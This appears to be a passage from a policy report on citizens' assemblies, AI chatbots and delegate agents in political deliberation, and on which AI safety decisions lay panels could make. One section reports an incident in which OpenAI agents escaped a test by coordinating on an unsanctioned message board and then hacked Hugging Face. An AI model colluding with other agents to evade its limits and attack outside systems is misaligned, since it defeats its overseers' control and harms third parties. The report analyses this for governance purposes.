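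### The Swiss assembly

The Swiss assembly had more freedom than the company forums because its members chose which issues to tackle. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, received 734 completed questionnaires and found 177 people willing to give up four days. They then chose 40 of the 177 by weighted lottery.

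Volunteers for the panel on AI were more likely to have a degree than the people who answered the questionnaire (49% compared with 44%) and less likely to be on the political right (7% compared with 11%). The lottery lowered the share of graduates to 38% and raised the share on the right to 8%. It could not correct for the absence of the nine in ten people who never replied, some of whom may have felt they knew too little about AI.

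Panelists heard from experts and two members of parliament on the first weekend, then identified eight groups of issues and narrowed them to five. They finished with 20 proposals, some addressed to politicians and the rest to society. The proposals vary widely in how easy they would be to carry out.

- Parliament could create the federal office for AI that members wanted, although they left open what powers it should have.
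- Members proposed an independent body to audit whether AI users and providers follow good practice, but did not say what would count as a failure.
- They wanted a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. To collect it, officials would need a way to show that AI had caused a particular loss and to decide which company was responsible.
- A label would certify that a person had made a work, perhaps with a digital signature that nobody can forge.
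- A task force of officials, police and independent experts would fight cybercrime that AI has made worse.

The assembly's call for lasting public funding for AI research deserves some suspicion, because it gave EPFL as an example of who should receive the money. EPFL's AI centre had organised and partly paid for the event, and EPFL professor Marcel Salathé gave the main introduction to AI. Members may well have reached the same view without EPFL's involvement, since 57% of the people surveyed beforehand trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. In the exit questionnaire, members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but this is weak reassurance because they might not have noticed what the talks left out.

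### Snohomish County's assembly

The Snohomish County Council, north of Seattle, asked a narrower question about which government uses of AI residents would accept. Journalists had found that local officials in Washington state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes three weekends of presentations, discussion and role play. In one role play, a person having a medical emergency had to deal with an unhelpful AI phone operator.

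Sources disagree about the size of the assembly. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports 40 residents starting work in May, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives 40. KNKX, whose reporter attended, counted 29, and Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* also gives 29. The lower number fits the voting figures better, because one recommendation received 79% support, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no whole number of votes out of 40. Perhaps some of the original members dropped out.

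Thirty-five recommendations reached the 80% support needed to pass. Members wanted county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer an email, and the county to tell people whenever they are dealing with an AI system. They also wanted humans to make all final decisions, and residents to be able to take legal action if their data leaks. A new oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees would classify each AI system by risk and plan its audits. Most of these proposals are specific enough for a council to turn into rules, and councillors said they would consider doing so.

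The recommendation that got 79% was for the county to use AI as a tool for employees, not to replace whole departments. If all 29 members voted, one more vote in favor would have passed it, so one person's absence could have changed the assembly's position on jobs.

Some members wanted more time to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, but facilitators kept steering them back to matters the county controls. A few members wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers agreed to print them as an appendix. The county executive also kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, and several members complained that they were writing rules for people they could not question.

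### Which way opinions moved

Members of the Meta forum became more positive about AI, and the average member of the Swiss assembly reported a more favourable view at the end. This may mean that the public is too pessimistic about AI and that learning corrects the error. In the Meta forum, people who had known little about AI changed the most, which fits this explanation.

The organisers may also have influenced the result. Meta sells AI products and EPFL's centre does AI research, so both would probably like people to think well of AI. The Japanese panel on nuclear power shows that the method itself doesn't make people more favourable to whatever technology they discuss. Researchers could test for the organisers' influence by giving the same questions to two randomly chosen groups, one run by a company and the other by a consumer organisation.

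An independent non-profit ran the assembly in Snohomish County. KNKX's interviews suggest that enthusiasts and sceptics moved towards each other. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who used AI every day, began to take its social effects more seriously. Hillary Moralez had hoped to stop the county using AI altogether but came to see its value for translation. These are only two people, and they may have been more willing than others to talk to a reporter.

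Discussion can also change many individual answers without producing much more agreement. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms (2025)* describes a workshop on AI regulation in Taiwan in December 2024. 30% of participants changed their answers on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, a question on which opinions were relatively entrenched. But an index of agreement that developers must be accountable for harmful AI content rose only from 0.44 to 0.47.

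A more favourable view of AI did not make the Swiss members want less regulation. They proposed a new federal office, an audit body and a tax, and urged politicians to act without delay. Members of the agents forum likewise accepted riskier uses provided that companies added safeguards.

### What the panels did not decide

These panels mostly discussed how companies and public bodies should use existing AI systems. Members considered privacy, personalisation, discrimination, jobs, copyright and disclosure. These issues matter to people's lives, but they differ from questions such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. None of the panels decided how much risk of an AI catastrophe is acceptable, which test results should stop a company from releasing a model, or how fast development should go.

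The Swiss assembly came closest to discussing the pace of AI development. The introduction to its report says that AI is developing very rapidly, "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", and calls for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions by themselves. Members did not specify which decisions AI systems should be barred from making. They asked politicians to act faster, but did not propose limiting the pace of development.

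In Snohomish County, members debated something like a release threshold. One group proposed that the county should stop using an AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15%, while others preferred 5%. The debate shows that ordinary people can argue about where to set a limit. Setting one also takes a lot of technical work, because someone has to define an error. A licence plate camera that misreads a muddy plate should not have the same limit as an emergency system that misses a heart attack.

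Organisers' choice of questions explains much of the gap. A county can set rules for its own software but not for OpenAI's next model, and a company that pays for a forum is unlikely to ask whether it should stop developing its models. This explanation fits Switzerland less well, because members there chose their own issues. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Yet the members, who were drawn from the respondents, made no proposal aimed directly at that danger.

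There are several possible reasons. According to the assembly's report, the opening talks covered how AI works, what resources it needs, data security and Swiss projects, so members may have heard little about catastrophic risk. They also had only four days, and were making proposals for a country that is home to none of the leading frontier companies. Or they may have considered the danger and judged other problems more urgent. The remedy would depend on the reason. A fuller briefing would help if members had heard too little about catastrophic risk, but if they had set other priorities, organisers who wanted a verdict on it would have to ask about it directly.

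South Korea's government gave a citizen panel a specific choice about a nuclear reactor project that could cause a disaster, let both sides write the briefing, and paid experts to check the numbers. The equivalent for AI would be to ask a panel whether a particular company should release a particular model, and to give its members the safety test results.

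## AI tools that inform citizens or deliberate for them

A citizens' assembly needs weekends, moderators and expert speakers, so organisers can brief only a small group at a time. A chatbot can explain a bill to anyone at any time for almost nothing. If people are uninformed because learning takes too much effort, chatbots ought to help.

How much a chatbot helps overcome rational ignorance depends on which part of the voter's calculation it changes. It reduces the effort of studying an issue, and a good one may also correct more mistaken votes. But it can't make one vote among millions count for more, so it gives a self-interested voter no stronger reason to start studying.

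### How much effort chatbots save

So far, researchers have measured only small time savings. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues asked 1,147 British residents to research topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell in both groups, with almost no difference between the groups. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, about 10% less than the 19.8 minutes search engine users took. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey likewise found that Americans learned about as much with ChatGPT as with Google, and more than with no help.

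The table uses the earlier example of the voter who needed 16 hours, at $25 an hour, to study the candidates' AI policies. The last row is for a hypothetical tool that is much better.

| Time needed to learn the same amount | Cost | Return minus cost, own benefit of $10,000 | Return minus cost, $100 for every American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, without AI | $400 | About −$400 | −$345 |
| 14.4 hours, a 10% saving | $360 | About −$360 | −$305 |
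| 1 hour | $25 | About −$25 | +$30 |

Studying leaves a selfish voter worse off in every row of the table, but it benefits a voter who cares about everyone once the tool is good enough. Today's tools may already be good enough, because current models are far better than the 2024 models used in the British trial. Easier access to information should therefore do the most for people who already want to vote well for others' sake.

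Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, tested both the effort of becoming informed and the motive to do so. In October 2024 they gave 1,463 California voters either the official guide to a ballot measure or a chatbot that drew its answers from the guide. Voters earned 20 cents for each correct quiz answer. On questions that required reading deep into the guide, the chatbot raised the share of correct answers from 76% to 89% and cut the time taken by about 10%. It also roughly halved the share of answers that were confident but wrong.

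A week later, participants took another quiz without either source, and the two groups did equally well. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, found a similar pattern among about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Discussing misleading photo captions with a chatbot slightly improved their ability to spot false claims, but the advantage was gone within a week. Forgetting matters less for a voter who fills in a postal ballot with the chatbot open than for someone who hears a company's advertisement about a safety bill and has to judge it on the spot.

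### Whether people want the information

The California voters could keep using their guide or chatbot after the first quiz, and the researchers sent them a reminder with a link. Only about 13% of the guide group and 14% of the chatbot group opened it again in the following week, although the election was less than a month away. The chatbot also had no clear effect on turnout. We would expect these results if the main obstacle were a lack of motive, though some participants may have felt they had already learned enough.

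The chatbot did make people slightly more curious. At the end of the first survey, 12% of chatbot users looked up another ballot measure without being paid to, compared with 7% of those with the guide. Chatbot users also spent longer looking for answers to questions they had said would help them decide (44 seconds, compared with 25), but were no more likely to find them. Perhaps some people simply enjoy asking a chatbot more than reading a 144-page guide. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) also emphasizes motivation, concluding that people's engagement, and their confidence that they can understand and influence politics, matter more for learning than a chatbot's explanations do.

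Most voters have not made chatbots a main source of political information. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that 13% of eligible British voters used one to look into political questions before the 2024 election. In a May survey of registered voters in the United States, reported in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Only 9% of undecided voters said so, and these voters were less likely to seek information from any source. Much of people's political use of AI is practical. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 89.5% of users' political messages involved finding information, writing or handling documents.

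Voters can get AI answers without opening a chatbot. In the Caucus AI survey, 62% of respondents expected to use Google Search, which often puts an AI summary above the results. Downs called this free information, and its quality matters more than how easy it is to get.

Ross (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy's Information Problem* that easily obtained information could improve government even if many voters never look at it. A challenger or journalist could use AI to find out that a senator had voted against most constituents' wishes, and the senator could become more careful for fear of this. The argument fits the theory of rational ignorance well, because challengers and journalists have strong reasons to search. However, voters must still notice what challengers and journalists find and care about it.

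### Accuracy and persuasion

A voter who consults a chatbot to save effort has little reason to check its answers. Before the 2026 midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. The States United Democracy Center asked ChatGPT and Google's AI common questions and found that the two directed voters to official state election websites less than half the time. According to the newsletter Anchor Change, the think tank Demos asked AI services about three Scottish constituencies and received misinformation, including invented scandals, in response to 34% of its questions.

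These results are consistent with the trials in which people learned true things. The British trial covered much-discussed national subjects, and BallotBot answered from a single official document, whereas a chatbot asked about a local candidate has far less information to draw on. AI policy resembles both situations, since much has been written about the danger in general but very little information about an unreleased model is public.

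Chatbots can also change people's opinions. heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising* describes experiments before elections in the United States, Britain and Poland in which short conversations moved some preferences by about ten percentage points. VCU News' *Here are five primary dangers from political AI chatbots* adds that the chatbots' factual claims were not always accurate. However, in a second trial of 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that a model told to persuade or flatter users changed their beliefs no more than the ordinary version did. Those users were researching factual questions, and persuasion may be harder there than in a conversation about a candidate.

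Simple warnings seem to help people resist persuasion by chatbots. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it is trying to. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation also gives some protection.

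Warning users about a distortion helps less when they like it. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, analyse a mathematical model of an AI adviser built to be accurate but also to please its user. In the model, the advice tilts towards what the user would like to believe. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake flattery for fact, and better-informed users get better advice. If real chatbots behave like this, they would encourage what Caplan calls rational irrationality and help ignorant voters least.

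### DeliberationBench

Persuasion is not always harmful, since a good briefing also changes minds. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the standard for telling good influence from bad. It takes 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, including America in One Room and the US part of Meta's forum on chatbots. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online, recorded their opinions, and assigned each person one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1.

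Three-quarters of the participants discussed policy with the model for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone then gave their opinions again. For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change with the change in the original poll.

The chatbots tended to move people towards the same proposals that deliberation had. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the proposals on chatbots (p = 0.01). It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so the content of the policy conversations must have caused it, rather than using a chatbot or answering the questions twice. The six models had very similar effects. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views.

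This is encouraging, because nobody had told the models to imitate a deliberative poll. But a correlation shows only that the two sets of changes rise and fall together. Suppose a poll changed support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points. A chatbot that changed it by +0.2, 0 and −0.2 would correlate perfectly with the poll, and so would one that changed it by +2, +1 and 0. The first chatbot changes support only a fifth as much as the poll, and the second chatbot's change is one point too high for every proposal. A correlation can therefore miss the kind of systematic bias that matters most when millions of people use the same tool.

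The result also doesn't show that the new opinions were better informed. Models may have learned from the same experts who supplied the polls' briefings, in which case both would repeat those experts' mistakes. Of the 65 proposals, 36 were about how chatbots should behave, and none was about releasing dangerous models. The study also left out immigration, where opinions in Dallas had moved a great deal, because the relevant facts had changed since the poll.

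The chatbots did not reproduce one important effect of the original polls, which narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale of 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations, the gap was essentially unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree with their users too readily, though they did not test this. In Dallas, Republicans and Democrats had to answer each other in person, whereas chatbot users can end a conversation whenever it becomes uncomfortable.

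Finally, the study measured models in close to their default state. The shifts were modest compared with those in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), where researchers instructed models to persuade. A company or campaign could give such an instruction at any time, so a good result for a model today is weak evidence about next year's version.

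### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help people agree on a text. M. H. Tessler and colleagues introduced the Habermas Machine, which does this in rounds, in *Science* in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can make decisions legitimate.

1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts several statements for the group. The system predicts how each participant would rank them and selects the one with the broadest expected support.
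3. Participants read the selected statement and write criticisms of it.
4. The model uses the opinions and criticisms to write a revised statement.

If participants were asked whether to license AI models, one might fear a catastrophe and another might fear that only rich companies could afford a licence. The system might then propose licensing only the largest models. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a large British study preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators.

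People can agree on a false statement. If every participant believes that China leads in AI, a draft based on that belief will be popular. The Habermas Machine finds common ground among the opinions people bring, but it does not brief them or let them question experts.

Later work has tried to handle more people and more disagreement. One method produces a set of statements that represents different camps in proportion to their size, instead of a single compromise. Washington, D.C. began using Deliberation.io, a platform for public discussion, in 2025 (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). Tools like these could summarise millions of answers, as Landemore's plan for a worldwide consultation through chatbots would require. But Low and colleagues point out that they save time for the mediator, not for the participants, who must still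 read, write and come back for the next round.

### Habermolt

Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues described in May 2026, removes most of that work. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent periodically looks through the open debates and joins those where its notes seem sufficient. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks all the proposed statements. A voting rule then picks the winner. The user does not have to be present or even know the debate is happening.

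The agents' opinions were suspiciously similar. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that agents filled gaps in their notes with views from the underlying model.

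Users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email showed them an action that might have misrepresented them. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. A correction also changed only what the agent wrote afterward, so its earlier opinions on similar questions stayed in place.

The winning statements were rather vague. Two language models rated how easily a policymaker could act on them, and their average ratings were 2.2 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. When a single model read all the opinions and wrote a deliberately specific statement, the scores rose to 3.9 and 2.9, but the statement represented the agents less well. Human committees have the same difficulty, because people find more to object to in a text that names a regulator and a deadline.

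### Pluralistic agents

Anthis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago published a larger test in November 2026. In their system, called pluralistic agents, AI agents each represent a different person in a discussion. The 746 American participants divided a budget among four priorities on AI safety topics. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each participant tried three processes in random order.

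| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Discussion | Took part in a discussion with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic Agents | Gave an interview to an agent, which then represented them in a discussion with other agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI model, which wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

People preferred to speak for themselves, but they liked having an agent better than handing their views to a single AI. The agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between Single AI and Direct Discussion on a longer questionnaire, but only about half of it on the simple scale in the table. They closed 82% of the fairness gap, and participants did not rate Direct Discussion as significantly fairer than having an agent.

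In Direct Discussion, the other four members were AI agents, so it was not a citizens' assembly. Participants split evenly when Anthis and colleagues asked them to compare agents with a discussion among humans, but nobody in the study had tried such a discussion. The ratings also measure how people felt about the process, not whether it produced a good budget.

A separate experiment tested what gives an agent influence. It used 5,947 discussions among agents that represented simulated people, and measured how close the final budget came to what each person had wanted. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Speaking later also helped. Being more logical made no significant difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least.

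A stubborn, talkative person in a human group risks annoying the others. With AI agents, anyone who learned this tactic could instruct their agent once and use it in every discussion. If everyone did so, the advantage might disappear, but the discussions would be full of long-winded agents that refused to compromise. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but have not yet tested this. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating the system.

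Agents can also agree too easily. In an earlier test with 1,000 discussions, agents drafted rules in ordinary language for swarms of AI agents. They always reached agreement at the first opportunity, so the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another.

### Does delegation cure ignorance?

A citizen who knows nothing about AI evaluations might be well served by an agent that does, just as a patient who knows no chemistry can get the right medicine from a good doctor. But the citizen will probably never find out if the agent argues for the wrong AI policy, whereas a patient notices if the treatment fails.

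Citizens have little reason to check their agents, just as they have little reason to study the policy, because correcting one agent among millions would almost never change the result. Hardly any of Habermolt's users made corrections, even though each had far more influence in debates with at most a few dozen agents.

It is also unclear what the agent should argue for. If a user opposes a slowdown because they wrongly believe that China is ahead, a faithful agent will repeat the mistake with better arguments. An agent could instead argue for what the user would want if they knew the facts, which would come closer to enlightened preferences. But it would then have to decide which of the user's opinions are mistakes and which are values, and a user who never checks those decisions could not tell whether they reflect good judgement or the opinions of the agent's maker.

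Taking part in person also teaches people something that delegation may not. In the DeepMind study, participants changed their own budgets by 15.4 percentage points after Direct Discussion and by 13.9 after an agent had represented them. The difference is small, but participants gave their opinions again straight afterwards, which was an occasion to reconsider them. A Habermolt user who ignores the weekly email has no such occasion.

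Who controls the agents matters most when the subject is AI itself. In the DeepMind study with human participants, the same Google model ran the agents and wrote the policies. If one company's model represented every citizen in a debate on regulating AI companies, a slight bias in its answers would affect every side. Even with a million agents, if any two agents' votes had a correlation of 0.1, the overall vote share would vary as much as that of about ten independent voters. Letting people choose among several companies' models would help less if, as DeliberationBench found, different models influence people in similar ways.

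The best argument for agents is that they could use information that citizens can't see. Anthis and colleagues suggest using them where a company or government cannot share private information, which could include the safety test results of an unreleased model. A citizens' assembly could not keep such results secret as easily. The study did not test this use, which would make oversight harder because users could not read the evidence behind their own agent's vote. An independent body could run the agents on its own computers, but it would still depend on the company to report its test results completely and honestly.

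## Which AI safety decisions suit lay judgement, and who would decide instead

Deciding on AI safety involves at least four tasks: stating values and acceptable risk, diagnosing technical incidents, choosing emergency responses, and reviewing whether institutions acted properly. People who argue about whether citizens should decide often treat these as a single decision, but a lack of technical knowledge matters far more in some than in others.

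An incident in July 2026 raised all four. According to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Investigators needed specialist skills and access to OpenAI's records to find out how the agents escaped. Citizens could add very little to that work, and showing a large panel the details of a working attack could be dangerous.

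Somebody also had to stop the agents, and no assembly can meet quickly enough to do that. An assembly could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, such as how long they may shut down a model and who must approve an extension. The rules would have to be fairly general, because an assembly that met in January would probably not have foreseen agents conspiring on a message board.

Afterwards, Onwurah asked the government what reporting requirements applied and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Citizens could help answer such questions, because they do not need to understand the attack to judge whether a company warned the victims promptly or broke a promise. But they would still depend on the investigators, and could easily clear a company that hid its records.

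Citizens are best suited to stating values. Engineers know more than the public about how likely agents are to escape, but they cannot infer from this how much risk of escape other people should accept for faster research.

### A disputed release

Many real decisions mix these tasks. Suppose a company wants to release a model that is good at designing medicines and also at breaking into hospital computers. The company estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model will contribute to an attack that kills 10,000 people, while outside evaluators estimate a 1 in 100 chance. Waiting six months for better safeguards would remove the danger but delay medicines that would have saved 20 lives.

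| Chance of an attack | Expected deaths if the company releases now | Deaths if it waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (company) | 1 | 20 | Release |
| 1 in 100 (evaluators) | 100 | 20 | Wait |

Waiting saves more lives if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 500. That chance, the 20 lives and whether six months would be enough are questions of fact, but how to weigh the deaths is a question of values. If citizens consider a death in an attack five times as bad as a death from a delayed medicine, perhaps because the victims never agreed to the risk, the threshold falls to 1 in 2,500.

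Facts and values are harder to separate when nobody can measure the chance. If a panel gives the evaluators only a 20% chance of being right and the company 80%, the weighted average of their estimates is about 1 in 480. That is high enough that the panel should wait, if it counts all deaths equally. The panel therefore has to decide how far to trust each side. That depends partly on who has been right before, and partly on how much proof the panel demands from a company that wants to expose other people to a risk.

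Anthropic has had disputes of this kind with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Someone could agree with METR about the evidence and still think the risk very low, so the dispute was partly about how much proof a company should give the public.

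In its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Whether to describe 1.97 as "below two" or "about two" depends on whether a false alarm or a missed warning would be worse, and more data would not settle that.

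A panel that ruled only on releases would also miss some of the danger from unreleased models. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the summer's cyberattacks came from models that companies were still developing and testing. Companies also use models that they never release. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, discusses one that scored 62.8% on a test of replacing Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Outsiders can only guess why Anthropic kept the model private, but the commentary suggests that it may have been too specialised, too dangerous or too useful to rivals.

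### Landemore's global consultation

Hélène Landemore's plan would ask people worldwide what values AI should follow. In the first stage, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. The companies can already do this because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach about a billion people a month. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI.

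People would then discuss the draft online, replace the recommendations they disliked, and correct the reasons the models gave for those they kept. The final global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts, drawing on the results of national assemblies and referendums. Landemore thinks the United Nations would be the natural body to convene the global assembly. Citizens' Track on AI has published recommendations for including citizens in the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

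Even a billion replies could misrepresent world opinion. Suppose a billion chatbot users, about an eighth of humanity, take part, and 60% of them want strict limits on AI, compared with 40% of everyone else. True support is then 42.5%, but the consultation would show 60%, and adding more users with the same views would not correct the error. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI are also not officially available in mainland China, so Chinese companies would have to run a large part of the consultation, under a government that has its own preferences about the answers.

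The models could also distort the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the apparent values of 25 frontier models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or more individualist than any society. She suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions they dropped, and reporting the results by region. Westerners might care most about privacy, for example, and Africans and Indians about development and control of their own data. But if most models lean towards individualism, a debate among them may not reveal the bias. The human discussions in the later stages are a better safeguard, but Landemore would drop those stages if time ran out.

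A lottery would make the final assembly's membership fairer but create a political problem. In an assembly of 100 that matched the world's population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. The American government would have to accept limits on American companies from a body that was 96% foreign.

### Reassuring rivals

Landemore and Audrey Tang propose that an independent assembly also help competitors slow down together. American companies are racing one another, and the United States is racing China. The two races are connected because fear that China would win is the main argument in Washington against binding rules.

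Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt. If every hunter stays at their post, they catch a stag and everyone eats well. If one leaves to chase a hare, the stag escapes. Each hunter would rather share the stag, but will settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. The invented numbers below show how much one country gains from each combination of choices.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
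|---|---|---|
| The country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The country races | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Slowing down is better only if p is above two-thirds. A country that is 50% confident will race, but credible evidence that its rival had slowed down could lead it to slow down too.

This works only if a shared slowdown is worth more than winning the race alone. Suppose winning alone is worth 5, but everyone gets nothing if the winner's AI causes a catastrophe. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% values winning at 3, as in the table. If it puts the chance below 20%, it values winning at more than the 4 it would get from a shared slowdown, so it will race even if it is certain its rival has stopped. The argument for assurance therefore depends on governments taking the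 risk seriously, but President Trump called the risk a hoax in September.

In Landemore and Tang's view, assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. An assembly cannot do the verification, since its members could not inspect a training run or diagnose an incident, but it could choose the inspectors, set the risk thresholds and announce when a company refused entry. Rivals can also inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they destroyed nuclear missiles. That would be harder with AI, because an inspector could learn how a rival trains its models and take the method home. Neutral inspectors would reduce this danger, though it isn't obvious that an assembly would choose them better than a treaty organisation.

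### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR's study of Anthropic shows how hard it would be to give an assembly the evidence it needs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

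METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. This matters to anyone deciding how fast AI should advance, because models that help build better models faster could leave little time for safety work.

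The public can check only part of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. One of the main measures still public is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which METR found to be rising 1.9 times as fast as before. But that figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods, and falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models. An assembly with only these numbers could not tell whether progress had nearly tripled in speed or hardly changed, and would have to trust METR about the redacted evidence.

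Anthropic has refused to give the full report to elected politicians too. In a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company told a House of Commons committee that it could not provide the unredacted version, and conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to withhold the report from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by December 11.

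Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If the missing pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could make the race worse. But the redactions also protect the company from criticism, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material is dangerous. Anthropic had even more control over an earlier review of how its models might misbehave. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed publication, though it did not redact anything. A rival government would hardly trust a reviewer whose reports the company could block.

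In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible, so that outside scientists have to trust them only to be honest, not to judge every difficult question correctly. Those scientists could then expose evaluators who were too friendly to a company. Citizens would benefit indirectly, because an assembly can hear from several independent scientists only if those scientists have seen the evidence.

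A legislature could also give an assembly the power to demand documents and let its members read them in a closed room, much as criminal juries sometimes hear secret evidence. But the members could not fully explain their verdict to everyone else, and even complete access might not settle the matter. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

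### Speed and enforcement

A slow panel is a bigger problem when the technology is speeding up. If AI now improves twice as fast as it used to, a six-month assembly will span what was once a year of progress. DemNext sees the delay as a possible advantage, since deliberation may slow decisions just enough to make them safe and legitimate. But deliberation will slow decisions only if companies have to wait for the assembly's report.

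A standing panel could answer faster. A proposal in Tech Policy Press describes a council of 100 representative Americans who would train for three months and serve for two years, choosing constitutions for AI models from a pool drawn partly from the frontier companies. Members would learn the basics only once, but much of their training could go out of date within two years. Experts from government and industry would write the training materials, so the companies would supply some of the options and also help train the people choosing between them.

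An assembly would also have trouble making anyone obey. Landemore compares her global constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. A declaration would take years to acquire the authority she hopes for. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable supplies of chips. These penalties could work against a country that depends on others for its chips, but much less well against the United States, which controls much of the supply.

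### Company leaders, officials, legislators and experts

All of the groups that could decide instead of the public have incentives and weaknesses of their own.

| Group | Main incentives | Likely bias | Record in forecasting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
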